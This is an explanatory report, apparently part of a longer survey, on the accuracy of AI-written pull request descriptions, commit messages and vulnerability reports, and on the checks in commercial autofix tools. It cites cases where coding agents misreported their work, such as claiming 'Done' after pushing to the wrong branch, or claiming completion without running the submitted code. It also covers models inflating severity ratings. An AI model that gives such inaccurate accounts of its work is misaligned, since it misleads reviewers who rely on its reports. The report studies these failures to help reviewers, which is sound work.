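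Phantom changes can be harder to spot when most of the description is true. In one session that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent reported "7 locations updated" after adding a tooltip to an app. One of the seven, a button on a chart, had received only the line that imports the tooltip code, so no tooltip appeared there. In another, the agent merged the requested changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work and reported "Done". But it had pushed to a different branch from the one the pull request tracked, so the pull request didn't contain the changes.

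### Whether reviewers notice

Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the high-mismatch pull requests and 80.0% of the others. For bug fixes, the rates were 17.7% and 73.6%. Reviewers may notice when a description doesn't match the code, though the results for each agent make this much less certain than the overall rates suggest. If they do notice, there is less reason to worry that fluent text makes bad patches easier to accept.

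| Agent | High-mismatch requests | Accepted, high mismatch | Accepted, all others |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 234 | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| OpenAI Codex | 128 | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Cursor | 31 | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Devin | 11 | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| Claude Code | 2 | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| All | 406 | 28.3% | 80.0% |

Copilot accounts for more than half of the high-mismatch requests, and maintainers merged only 8 of its 234. Without Copilot, the acceptance rate is about 62% for high-mismatch requests and 82% for the others, so the gap shrinks from 52 percentage points to 20. Of the other four agents, only Codex has a statistically significant gap.

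Maintainers also accepted Copilot's requests less often in general, but that explains only a small part of the difference. If they had accepted each agent's high-mismatch requests as often as its other requests, the overall acceptance rate for high-mismatch requests would have been 69%. Most of the remaining gap comes from those 234 Copilot requests, which maintainers accepted less often than Copilot's other requests.

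Many of these pull requests were probably unfinished. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress) or phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". If an agent writes a description at the start of a task and then stops, the changes it planned become phantom changes. A maintainer can notice that a pull request is empty and close it without reading the description carefully. The paper doesn't give the number of empty or unfinished requests or break down the bug fixes by agent, so unfinished work may also explain the 17.7%.

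The amount of discussion also counts against the idea that reviewers were catching false claims. High-mismatch requests averaged 0.42 reviews and 0.37 comments, compared with 0.74 and 0.64 for the others. These differences are small, but a reviewer who had found a false claim would be more likely to leave a comment. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarizes earlier work on a hand-labelled set of agent pull requests, where most of the rejections came from reviewers abandoning them, duplicates, and failing builds or tests. A reviewer can reject a request for any of these reasons without reading its description.

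Gong and colleagues also fitted a regression that controlled for the agent, the type of task, the amount of changed code and the number of files. High mismatch was still associated with lower acceptance. But the controls they list don't include whether the work was finished or passed its tests. An agent that loses track of a task may well produce both a bad patch and a false description, and reviewers could then reject the patch because of its code. The 25-point gap for Codex is the best evidence that some reviewers notice mismatches, since Codex's were mostly understated scope and placeholder text, but bad code could explain that gap too.

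Merged requests with high mismatch took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16.0 for the others. Gong and colleagues describe the difference as around 40 wasted hours per request. However, time to merge is mostly waiting, and a few very slow requests inflate the average. The breakdowns by agent and task cover only 112 of the 115 merged high-mismatch requests and imply an average of about 34 hours, so the missing three must have averaged about 850 hours. The same breakdowns imply an average of about 13 hours for the other merged requests.

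### How often generated messages contain invented content

Checking messages by hand gives a much higher error rate than Gong and colleagues' score does. Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025), in *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, had three models write commit messages for the same 268 commits and labelled the results. Depending on the model, 14.2% to 21.6% of the messages contained a hallucination, usually a statement that conflicted with the code change. One message described a fix for "protocol version 3", while the new code applied only to versions below 3. A reader skimming the diff could easily see the 3 and miss the "less than" sign.

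The models had 220 million to 8 billion parameters, and the researchers had fine-tuned them on commit messages by human developers, so the rates don't apply to today's coding agents. The annotators couldn't judge another 5.6% to 16.4% of messages without knowing more about the project.

*CommitSuite* (Wan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger models almost never invented changes in their commit messages. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote messages for 1,000 commits. DeepSeek-V3, as the judge, found that at most 1.5% of any model's messages described a change that wasn't in the diff, and none of GPT-4.1's did.

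The judge isn't accurate enough to measure rates this low, though larger models very likely invent fewer changes. Its verdicts on this question matched human labels 90.3% of the time, and it was also one of the six models under test. It passed only 49.6% of a sample of messages by human developers. Developers surely don't invent changes in half of their commits, so the judge may have failed many messages for being short or vague. The test was also easier than ordinary work, because Wan and colleagues removed unusually large commits and any that touched more than one programming language. It also checked only for invented changes, so a message that gave the wrong reason for a real change could pass.

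Two other studies compare agents with people by measuring how similar their descriptions are to the code or to other text. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) covers 33,596 agent pull requests and 6,618 human ones. Agents' commit messages were slightly more similar to the code than people's were (0.72 against 0.68), but their pull request descriptions were slightly less similar to the commits they summarised (0.86 against 0.88). *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports that agents' descriptions were at least as similar to their diffs as human descriptions were.

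These similarity scores mostly measure whether two texts are about the same thing, so "adds a null check" and "removes a null check" would score as very similar. When Gong and colleagues used a measure of this kind to find mismatches, it flagged 60% of all pull requests, and only 8.3% of its warnings in the labelled sample were correct.

### Asking a model to find the mismatch

A model given both the commit message and the diff should detect mismatches better than a similarity score. To test this, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeFuse-CommitEval*, had Claude Sonnet 4 alter commit messages from Apache projects in one of seven ways, such as changing a file name or adding a change that never happened. Filtering left 19,967 inconsistent messages and 32,160 consistent ones. A manual check of 700 altered messages confirmed that 694 were inconsistent. Six open-weight models were then given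 each message with its diff and classified the pair as matching or not.

On average, the models probably missed about 36% of the inconsistent messages. The paper reports that they caught 86% of these and correctly passed 64% of the consistent ones, but the two figures appear to be swapped. The paper also lists how often each model caught each kind of alteration. For gpt-oss-20B, averaging those rates, weighted by the number of messages of each kind, gives 79.9%, which is exactly the rate the paper lists for consistent messages. The rates for Llama-3.1-8B match in the same way. Inconsistent messages also made up 1,272 of the 1,507 messages that all six models got wrong.

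The three best models found some kinds much more easily than others:

| What the altered message got wrong | gpt-oss-20B | Kimi-K2 | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed an extra change | 95.8% | 94.3% | 84.3% |
| Named the wrong file | 90.5% | 91.0% | 78.8% |
| Named the wrong component | 88.4% | 91.5% | 76.8% |
| Named the wrong function | 83.2% | 82.2% | 65.9% |
| Left out a change | 81.3% | 84.7% | 73.3% |
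| Gave the wrong operation, such as "add" for "remove" | 75.4% | 82.3% | 73.6% |
| Gave the wrong purpose | 52.2% | 67.4% | 50.0% |

A wrong purpose is the hardest mismatch to find because the diff often contains nothing that contradicts it. One commit to the database Apache Doris deleted a debugging line that could make a function return zero. The altered message described the deletion correctly but gave its purpose as "improved monitoring", when the developers had removed the line because it could cause a bug. The models accepted the message with every prompt the researchers tried. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Kimi-K2's detection of wrong purposes to 82%, but it also raised the share of consistent messages that Kimi-K2 wrongly flagged from 17% to 22%.

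False alarms would be a problem in practice because most descriptions have no serious mismatch. gpt-oss-20B wrongly flagged 11% of the consistent messages. If 3% of pull requests had a mismatch, it would raise about 24 correct warnings and 105 false ones per 1,000 requests. The real proportion of false alarms could be higher, because Zhang and colleagues kept an original message only if Claude wrote an equivalent one from the diff alone. This removed 36% of the human messages and left the ones that were easiest to recognise as consistent.

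Models also detect an incorrect description of correct code more easily than incorrect code with a correct description. *Measuring LLM Trust Allocation Across Conflicting Software Artifacts* (2026) reports a test of seven models on Java functions and their documentation comments. Faults in the comments raised the models' detection rates by 55 to 77 percentage points, while faults in the code raised them by 14 to 43. Code faults are usually worse for a reviewer, because the patch is wrong but the description matches the right one.

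Atlassian, a software company, has tested a model judge on the related task of finding unsupported claims in AI-written review comments, which criticise a change instead of describing it (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *HalluJudge*). One comment warned of SQL injection (slipping commands into a database query) in a change that contained no SQL. Annotators found unsupported claims in 32 of 143 comments. The best version of the judge had a precision, recall and F1 score (which combines the two) of 0.85.

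That recall can't refer to the 32 bad comments alone, because catching 27 of them gives 0.84 and catching 28 gives 0.88. The scores are probably averages over good and bad comments. If the averages are weighted by the number of comments of each kind, the judge classified about 85% of all comments correctly, while approving every comment would have been correct for about 78%.

The paper also reports that the judge's verdicts were 67% aligned with the preferences of Atlassian's developers, who had given a thumbs up or thumbs down to 557 comments. This figure is the average of two rates. 69% of the comments the judge approved had a thumbs up, and the judge approved 65% of the comments with a thumbs up. But 66% of all the comments had a thumbs up, so the judge's approval added very little information. Approving every comment would have given rates of 66% and 100%, for a higher average of 83%.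 A thumbs up doesn't prove that a comment was accurate, so this result is stronger evidence of a flaw in the measure than of a flaw in the judge.

### What a quick check can catch

A reviewer can find many mismatches without a detector or a close reading of the code. Gong and colleagues suggest looking for an empty diff, leftover template text, and a description that is too short for the amount of code. A reviewer can also use the list of changed files and the test log for a few more checks that take a minute or two.

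| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Look for an empty diff or a marker such as "[WIP]" | A plan that the agent never carried out | One missing change among several real ones |
| Compare the description with the list of changed files | A promised test or document that isn't there | A new test that never triggers the bug |
| Look for changed files that the description doesn't explain | Understated scope | Extra behaviour in a file the reviewer expected to change |
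| Check which commit the test log belongs to | A claim based on an earlier version of the code | A passing test that covers less than the description claims |

New dependencies in the file list deserve particular attention. Zhang and colleagues give the example of event-stream, a widely used JavaScript library. In 2018, a commit with a routine-sounding message added a dependency with code for stealing the keys to Bitcoin wallets, and nobody noticed for months.

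The check on the test log matters because agents sometimes edit their code after testing it. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, includes a case where GPT-5.6 Sol said its final program produced the required reports on both development cases, but it had never run the version it submitted. All nine unsupported final reports in that analysis claimed that the work was complete, while the record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. It therefore makes sense to spend more time checking claims of completion than admissions of incomplete or failed work.

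Quick checks work worst when a description is right about the edit but wrong about its effect. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, a search page showed only some of a project's serious security findings. The agent raised the service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to "see all HIGH+CRITICAL findings". The diff contained that change, but the page's search code, which the agent hadn't touched, still requested 100 results at a time, so the new default never applied. The file list would have seemed consistent with the description. To catch the problem, a reviewer would have had to find the code that calls the service or run a search with more than 100 matches.

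## How accurate the vulnerability descriptions attached to security fixes are

A reviewer can check much of a commit message against the diff, but a vulnerability description is harder to check because it also covers things the diff doesn't contain, such as who can reach the faulty code and how much damage they could do. Security staff often read these descriptions in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list of known flaws, and may never open the diff.

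CVE-2026-40033 is a flaw in FreeRDP, an open-source program for using one computer from another. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-40033* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, contains five claims that a reader can check separately:

| Claim | FreeRDP record | How to check it | What an error does to a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness class | Heap-based buffer overflow | Compare it with a crash report or an expert's label | Sends them looking for the wrong kind of mistake |
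| Root cause | The program checks one set of dimensions and copies with another | Trace the code, or test what the cause predicts | Makes a patch in the wrong place look right |
| Trigger and path | A malicious server sends the data | Run the attack | Hides a route that attackers can use |
| Affected versions | All before 3.26.0 | Run the attack on older releases | Leaves an older branch without the fix |
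| Severity | 8.8 out of 10, High | Score each factor separately | Makes them rush or postpone the review |

A description can also be true but incomplete. OSV's *CVE-2026-44421*, an entry for the same flaw in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, includes the condition that the attack works only if the user's program has the RDPGFX graphics extension enabled. INCIBE's description omits this condition.

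### Naming the weakness

Most descriptions take the weakness class from CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration), a numbered list of kinds of software mistake. Broad classes contain narrower ones, so one flaw can have several correct labels. INCIBE files the FreeRDP flaw under CWE-122, heap-based buffer overflow, which means writing past the end of a block of memory the program requested while running. Anthropic, whose Claude models found the flaw, lists it on its disclosure dashboard under a broader class, out-of-bounds write. Researchers who accepted only exact matches would count one of these labels as an error.

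In the largest recent test, Dixit, Dong and Li (2026, *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*) used a small language model to predict labels from the text of CVE entries. They trained it on entries from 2022 and 2023 and tested it on 36,325 from 2024. The weakness class it predicted matched the official label 70.9% of the time. It was right on only 7.0% of the 3,023 entries whose class wasn't among the 100 most common in the training data, which implies about 77% on the rest.

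This is partly a test of reading, since many entries name the weakness outright. Recognising a weakness in code is much harder. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) asked four models to judge 64 functions that contained a use-after-free, along with the fixed version of each. A use-after-free occurs when a program keeps using memory it has already released.

| Model | Right verdict (vulnerable or not) | Found the right weakness | Called both versions vulnerable |
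|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60% | 16% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 13% | 33% |
| Sonnet-5 | 59% | 13% | 42% |
| Gemma-4-26b | 46% | 3% | 58% |

Half of the functions were vulnerable, so random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The models did little better, and they rarely identified the weakness. But they saw only an extract of each program, and some of these flaws may be impossible to detect without the rest.

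A repair tool usually starts with more information. A crash report or scanner alert often includes a weakness class that the tool can copy, so the 3–16% figure is probably too pessimistic for descriptions attached to fixes. The 70.9% figure also doesn't apply to them, because a tool repairing a new flaw has no finished CVE entry to read.

### Right verdict, wrong cause

One of Hu and colleagues' examples is a function called `evict_entry`, which removes an item from a temporary store. It first calls `cache_remove`, which only takes the item's key out of an index. Then it lowers a count of how many parts of the program are using the item. If the count reaches zero, it frees the item and its name, then causes a use-after-free by passing the freed name to a logging function.

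A model correctly reported a use-after-free but gave the wrong location. An out-of-date comment beside `cache_remove` suggests that the function removes the item itself, which the model took to mean that the function frees the memory. It therefore blamed the next line, which reads the count. A developer who trusted the model could move that line above the call to `cache_remove`. The patch would match the description, but the program would still log a name after freeing it.

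Hu and colleagues report that about 60% of the correct verdicts in their manual audit came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but their breakdown by model casts doubt on whether that rate is typical. The breakdown covers false outside facts, such as a wrong reference to an earlier vulnerability, and claims that nobody could check against the code provided. Together, these affected at most 61% of Sonnet-5's answers and at most 28% of any other model's. The 60% figure may include other kinds of fabrication, or it may mostly reflect Sonnet-5's answers.

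At least one of the audit's own judgments also looks wrong. Sonnet-5 called the Linux function `kvm_ioctl_create_device` vulnerable both before and after its fix, citing CVE-2019-6974. Hu and colleagues count the citation as an error because, they write, that CVE is "a reference-counting defect, not a UAF" (use-after-free). But the CVE's public entry describes a reference-counting mistake in that function that leads to a use-after-free. The citation was therefore correct for the version before the fix, although the model was wrong to call the fixed version vulnerable.

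To check causes automatically, Hu and colleagues built VERA, which makes a model fill in a structured record instead of writing freely:

1. The model lists the relevant variables and every operation that allocates, frees or uses memory.
2. It records what happens to each variable along each path through the function.
3. It states which weaknesses it found and gives a verdict.
4. VERA compares the record with the code and looks for contradictions within it, using fixed rules for most checks and another model for the rest.

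For the `evict_entry` record, VERA can find that the code shows no memory being freed in `cache_remove` and that the model left out the places where `evict_entry` does free it.

Hu and colleagues ran VERA on records from six models and found errors about as often in records with right verdicts as in those with wrong ones. For example, variables or operations were wrong or missing in 51% of records with a right verdict and 48% of those with a wrong one, and the analysis contradicted itself or the verdict in 64% and 59%, respectively. These rates are a poor estimate of how often written descriptions are wrong, because some of the errors may be mistakes in filling in the form that wouldn't have appeared in ordinary prose. But the similar rates in the two groups mean that a reviewer who confirms that a flaw exists has learned very little about whether the stated cause is right.

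### A description that stops at the crash

The FreeRDP finding on Anthropic's dashboard is titled "Heap-buffer-overflow in sanitizer_common_interceptors.inc:827". That file belongs to a sanitizer, a debugging tool that stops a program when it misuses memory, and not to FreeRDP, so the title gives the place where the tool detected the bad write. A title is only the first line of a report, but this one shows how far a crash location can be from the cause.

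According to OSV, the real fault is in the FreeRDP function `gdi_CacheToSurface`, which copies a stored image onto a drawing surface. The function caps the image's edge positions at 65,535, the largest number 16 bits can hold, before checking whether the image fits. It then copies the image at its original size.

Suppose the surface is 65,535 rows tall, and a malicious server specifies a 40,000-row image starting at row 60,000. The bottom edge should be at row 100,000, but the function lowers it to 65,535 and accepts the image as fitting. Only 5,535 rows fit, so the copy writes the other 34,465 past the end of the surface's memory.

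Suppose a repair tool has only the title and this one attack. It finds the copy that crashed and adds a check that the image's rows fit below the starting point. The description reads, "Fixes a heap buffer overflow by checking bounds before the copy." The description matches the title and the diff, and the attack no longer works. But an image that is too wide can get past the original check in the same way, and the new check doesn't test width, so the extra pixels on the last row still land outside the surface's memory.

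This patch is invented, and FreeRDP fixed the real flaw in version 3.26.0. However, the coding agent's patch for mruby left a vulnerability partly open in much the same way. INCIBE attributes the FreeRDP overflow to a mismatch between the dimensions that FreeRDP checks and those it copies. That explanation would help a reviewer catch the problem with the invented patch, because it gives them a reason to check whether the patch handles both height and width.

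The phrase "checking bounds before the copy" is also an assurance, and reviewers may check assurances less than any other kind of claim. Liu and Gao tested this on models acting as reviewers by adding notes to C and C++ functions and presenting them as output from an analysis tool. Some notes falsely said that a check was present when it was missing. These lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. Notes that falsely said a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, often because the model looked for the check and found it.

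Telling AI reviewers to distrust the notes didn't reliably help. A separate step that checked each note against the code and showed the reviewer which ones were false raised accuracy by 12 points for one model. Another model had a smaller gain that wasn't statistically significant. Human reviewers may behave differently, but a description of a fix consists largely of assurances, so it makes sense to check those first.

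### Severity ratings run high

Most severity claims use CVSS (the Common Vulnerability Scoring System), which turns eight judgments into a score from 0 to 10. Four are about how hard the attack is, three are about the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and one is about whether the damage spreads beyond the component's security boundary. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and scores of 9.0 and above are Critical.

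Aqua Security's *CVE-2026-40033* (2026) lists Red Hat's judgments on the FreeRDP flaw. An attacker can work over a network, needs no account and faces no special obstacles, but a user has to take part, presumably by connecting to the malicious server. All three kinds of damage are high. With the standard CVSS weights, the calculation is

- impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³) = 5.87
- ease of attack = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84
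- score = 5.87 + 2.84 = 8.71, which CVSS rounds up to 8.8

The 0.62 weight applies when an attack needs a user to take part. If a description left that condition out, a scorer would use 0.85 instead, raising the score to 9.8 (Critical). Experts disagree about this flaw too, with INCIBE rating it High, Ubuntu rating it Medium, and Anthropic's dashboard listing it as Critical.

The four comparisons below use very different models and material, but in all of them the models' ratings tend to be too high.

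| Source | What the model worked from | Whose ratings counted as correct | Right severity level | Critical ratings that held up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 240 bug reports by outside researchers | Vendor and researcher together | 49.6% at best with prompting | Not given |
| Dixit and colleagues | 36,325 CVE entries | Official labels | 69.9% | 48.7% |
| Anthropic | Its own models' findings, 1,868 of them | Outside security firms | 88.0% | 56% (170 of 302) |
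| Pogorelec | 27 findings by Claude Mythos Preview | Maintainers and independent scorers | 48% (13 of 27) | 1 of 8 |

The first row comes from *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026), which tested eight older models. Rating every report Medium would have been right 39.2% of the time, and even the best prompt beat that by only about ten percentage points. When the prompts included an example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 Low reports.

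Feng and colleagues trace the errors to three misreadings. The models treated possible damage as demonstrated, assumed that serious damage had spread beyond the component, and filled gaps in the report with the worst case. For example, one report showed that a user could change an account's email address without a password. A newer model inferred, without support from the report, that an attacker could take over the account, and gave a score of 6.1. When the researchers restructured the report to separate its claims from the observed effects, the same model gave 4.2.

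They also point out that a high score needs only one plausible attack, while a low score requires ruling out anything worse. This helps explain why ratings based on source code also tend to be high. Pogorelec (2026), in *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, describes a flaw in Temporal Server that Mythos rated Critical because an attacker could control other users' workflows. The maintainers scored it 2.3 (Low) because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. Such requirements depend on how people deploy the software and may not appear in the source code.

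Anthropic's 88.0% is much better. Most findings were High, but rating all of them High would have matched the firms only 65% of the time. In about three-quarters of the disagreements, Claude's rating was higher than the firm's. The firms may have seen Claude's rating before choosing their own, in which case anchoring could explain some of the agreement. The 27 findings in the last row were tested more strictly because their raters included maintainers, who know how their software is used. They also had a larger share of Critical ratings, which are the least reliable in both comparisons.

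Accuracy on single judgments can overstate how well models rate severity. *From Description to Score* (2025) tested models on more than 31,000 CVE entries, and according to Feng and colleagues, GPT-5 got about 79% of individual judgments right. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would get all eight judgments right for about 15% of entries (0.79⁸), though the real share is probably higher. In the test by Dixit and colleagues, the trained model got all eight right for 48.8% of entries.

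Models sometimes make eight judgments and then give a score that doesn't follow from them. Before training, the small model in that test gave a score that matched its judgments for only 3.4% of a 2,000-entry sample. A tool can easily avoid this error by calculating the score with the formula instead of asking the model for it.

Until April 2026, the US standards institute NIST labelled nearly every CVE entry with a severity and a weakness class. It now prioritizes flaws that attackers are already exploiting and those in federal or critical software, so readers of other entries will depend more on ratings from whoever found the flaw.

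### Grading text by resemblance

The older systems for writing these descriptions learned from descriptions that developers had written. *Automated Description Generation for Software Patches*, from 2024, introduces PatchExplainer, which treats the task as translation from code into English. It takes as input the changed lines with any code they depend on, the names of the changed files and functions, and earlier descriptions by the same developer, which help it copy that developer's style. During training, the model also learns to predict which group of similar descriptions a patch belongs to.

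*Automated Description Generation for Software Patches* measures success by how closely the output resembles the developer's own text. One of its measures is BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts how many short runs of words in the output also appear in the reference. Suppose the reference for a FreeRDP fix is "check the original width and height before the copy":

| Generated text | Single words that match | Two-word runs that match | True of the fix |
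|---|---|---|---|
| "check the clamped width and height before the copy" | 8 of 9 | 6 of 8 | No |
| "validate the full image size first" | 1 of 6 | 0 of 5 | Yes |

The first text describes the original fault, since "clamped" here means lowered to 65,535, but it scores far better than the accurate second text. Measures that compare meaning would score the second text more fairly but could still give the first a high score.

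The developer-written descriptions that models are scored against can be wrong too. PatchExplainer opens with a fix that stops the video program FFmpeg from using a missing list. The developer described it as "Fix null pointer dereference in case of memleak", but in the code shown, the list is missing when the program fails to allocate memory, which isn't a leak. A model that corrected the mistake would score worse against this description than one that copied it.

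The human-written reference descriptions also leave out most of what a security reader needs. In a keyword search of about 24,200 of them, only 11.0% covered what the patch fixed, where and how. In a hand-checked sample, only 7.8% contained anything else, such as when the problem occurs. A generated description could therefore match its reference perfectly without mentioning a trigger, affected versions or severity.

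VulAdvisor, another system from 2024, writes repair advice from the vulnerable code before a patch exists. Its developers used ChatGPT to turn past fixes into reference suggestions and trained a smaller model to reproduce them, so similarity to the references partly measures agreement with ChatGPT. They also asked people to rate the suggestions and tested whether the advice helped repair tools produce better patches. That test is more useful than a similarity score, although good advice on how to change the code can still come with a wrong explanation of how an attacker would reach the vulnerability.

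### Checks before a report reaches maintainers

DARPA, the US defence research agency, largely avoided grading prose in its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. In the 2025 final, a patch had to stop the known attacks and leave the program working. Teams also earned points for inputs that triggered a vulnerability and for judging whether scanner-style reports from the organisers were genuine. They could earn more by linking a patch to the right input and report, but they lost points for a wrong link. These rules tested in practice whether an input triggered a vulnerability and whether a patch fixed the flaw it was linked to, but they didn't require a persuasive explanation of the cause.

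Anthropic's dashboard listed 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities by November 2, 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2%. The firms tried to reproduce each issue and wrote their own report if it was real. The 94.2% figure measures whether a flaw exists, so a finding can count as valid even if the model's original description gave the wrong cause. It also includes flaws in code that attackers can't normally reach. The reviewed findings weren't a random sample, since Anthropic prioritizes those that seem most serious.

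GitHub and Microsoft have been more selective. In a pilot of Microsoft's MDASH, they turned thousands of raw findings into 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). MDASH uses teams of AI agents to look for flaws and test whether an attacker could exploit them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Microsoft brings AI vulnerability-hunting tool to government cloud*).

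At most about one raw finding in 20 became a report. The rest weren't necessarily false, because a filter like this can also remove duplicates and minor flaws. The ratio is better evidence of how much work the pilot saved maintainers than of how accurate MDASH's descriptions were.

### Paths and versions

The evidence is strongest on severity. Researchers have compared thousands of AI ratings with human ones and found the same upward bias in several settings. There is also plenty of evidence on naming a weakness from an existing description, but much less on naming it from code, and even less on explaining its cause. The human audit covered 64 pairs of functions with one kind of flaw, and VERA's larger test relied on automatic checks.

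Running an attack only partly checks a description of how a vulnerability is triggered. It settles whether one input works, but the description often makes a broader claim about the path from the attacker to the faulty code. Hu and colleagues checked paths only within extracts of code, so their results can't show whether an outsider could reach that code. To test that, someone would have to set up the whole program as its users do and attack it from outside.

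Hardly anyone has measured how often machine-written descriptions give the wrong affected versions. Running the attack on every old release would help, but a release can contain the flaw and still not crash if its memory layout is different. FreeRDP users can see from INCIBE's "before 3.26.0" which version to install, but the range has no lower limit. A maintainer of a much older release would have to find out when the faulty check first appeared before deciding whether that release needs the fix.

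## What commercial autofix tools show the reviewer

Developers are more likely to read machine-written explanations in commercial products than in research tools. Vendors' documentation covers what the tool shows the reviewer and what it checks beforehand. It describes the checks on the code in detail but hardly mentions checks on the explanations, though vendors may do more than they document.

### Copilot Autofix

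CodeQL is GitHub's code scanner. Many of its queries trace untrusted data from where it enters a program (the source) to a dangerous operation (the sink). When CodeQL raises an alert, Copilot Autofix uses a language model to suggest a fix. *Found means fixed*, GitHub's announcement of the public beta, describes each suggestion as a natural-language explanation and a preview of the suggested code, which the developer could accept, edit or dismiss.

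The design has changed little since. GitHub's application card, a document on how its AI security features work and where they fail, describes these steps:

1. GitHub builds a prompt from the alert, the help text for the CodeQL query, short pieces of code around each place the alert refers to, and roughly the first ten lines of each file involved.
2. The model writes a code change and a text that explains it.
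3. If the suggestion fails internal testing, GitHub doesn't display it.
4. Otherwise, the suggestion appears beside the code in the pull request or on the alert's own page.

The model receives only fragments of the program, so anything in the explanation about the rest is a guess. That guess could easily be wrong for a bug like the one in `evict_entry`, where the diagnosis depends on what another function does with the memory.

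To monitor quality, GitHub runs Copilot Autofix on more than 2,300 alerts from public repositories whose code has tests. It merges each suggestion unedited, reruns the scanner and the tests, and checks whether the alert disappeared, new alerts appeared, the code has syntax errors, or any test result changed. A correct patch would pass these checks even if its explanation described a different bug. GitHub staff also spot-check many of the successful suggestions, but the card describes this as a check that the fix works, not that the explanation is true.

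The card lists 12 limitations, including that a suggestion may change what the program does, remove only part of the vulnerability or add a made-up software package. The list doesn't include wrong explanations. The card's specific advice on reviewing fixes mentions only the code, although for a different feature, which writes search patterns for leaked passwords, it recommends that users review the generated descriptions along with the patterns. The card also has a general warning about overreliance, but the example is a doctor who accepts an incorrect AI output.

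The omission matters because developers with little training in secure coding have the most to gain from a good explanation but are the least able to recognise a bad one. GitHub offers the tool because developers often have little such training and would otherwise have to research the vulnerability themselves.

### Agentic Autofix

GitHub's newer tool uses a coding agent. According to GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026), the agent starts when a user assigns an alert to Copilot. It explores the relevant files, writes a fix, reruns CodeQL, revises the fix if necessary and opens a draft pull request, usually within two to four minutes. Smith's *GitHub Brings AI Security Scanning to Pull Requests CodeQL Can’t Cover* (2026) reported the tool's general availability in October.

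The reviewer sees nothing until Copilot has tried to validate its fix. The pull request then contains a summary of the fix, the reason it closes the alert and the validation steps. According to GitHub's *Resolving code scanning alerts*, Copilot also notes in the pull request if it couldn't validate the fix or suspects that the alert was false. The reviewer can open the session log for details and ask for changes in a comment.

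This is a clear improvement on an explanation with no visible test result, but the reviewer still starts with the agent's own description of the evidence. Yang and colleagues often found unsupported claims in such reports, so a careful reviewer should open the log before relying on the list of validation steps.

A fix can also close an alert without removing the vulnerability. If a patch passes user input through a library function that CodeQL can't follow, the alert disappears, but the input may be as dangerous as before. Even a correct explanation of why the alert closed would not help the reviewer in this case.

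According to a preview-period version of GitHub's *About autofix for code scanning*, the rerun uses one standard set of queries, so it can't confirm a fix for an alert from a customer's own query or from CodeQL's larger "security-extended" set. If the rerun leaves out the query that found the problem, a clean result doesn't show that the problem is gone. GitHub also doesn't guarantee the quality of fixes for alerts from other companies' scanners.

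A team can partly close this gap by scanning the pull request with its own configuration, which should include the missing queries. The application card advises developers to confirm that the alert shows as resolved before merging.

Marcelo Oliveira, GitHub's vice president of product management, has since told Zorz (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Autofix and the question of who owns a bad AI*, that the agent reruns both GitHub's detection engines and the project's tests. The tests can catch a patch that clears the scanner's alert by breaking a feature, as long as the project has a test for that feature.

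One of those engines, AI Scan, is a language-model tool. GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests generally available* (2026) introduces it as a scanner for languages that CodeQL doesn't cover, such as PHP and Shell. Its findings carry an "AI" label and can include an explanation of the risk and a suggested fix. GitHub treats them as advice, so they can't block a merge. If Agentic Autofix reruns AI Scan to confirm a fix, the confirmation is another model's output, which is weaker evidence than an exploit that fails on the fixed code.

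Users can also assign Copilot up to 25 maintenance and reliability findings to fix in a single pull request (GitHub, *Remediate Code Quality findings with agentic autofix*, 2026). This saves work, but one description may have to cover 25 changes, and a false claim can be hard to notice among true ones, as it was in the report of seven updated locations.

### Azure DevOps and generated commit messages

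Microsoft's *Copilot Autofix for code scanning* describes a preview version of the tool for Azure DevOps, Microsoft's separate service for hosting and reviewing code. The developer reads the alert and selects "Generate fix". The tool opens a pull request whose description gives the alert's ID, its severity and a summary of the change. Reviewers inspect the changed files, edit them if necessary and approve the request. After the merge, the alert closes once the next scan no longer finds the problem.

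In this sequence, the reviewer decides on the fix before seeing the scanner's result for it. Microsoft warns that suggestions may not be correct, complete or secure and tells users to test them before merging, so the reviewer has to produce the evidence that a fix is sound.

*Introducing Agentic Autofix for code and dependencies* (Jiang, 2026) announced an agent-based version in October. It also handles alerts from other scanners and vulnerable dependencies (outside software packages that the project uses). The agent can review and refine its change before it opens a pull request with an explanation. Jiang doesn't mention a scanner rerun at that stage. For dependencies, the alert can show how a vulnerability ranks by predicted likelihood of exploitation, which helps a team choose what to fix first but doesn't show whether the patch is correct.

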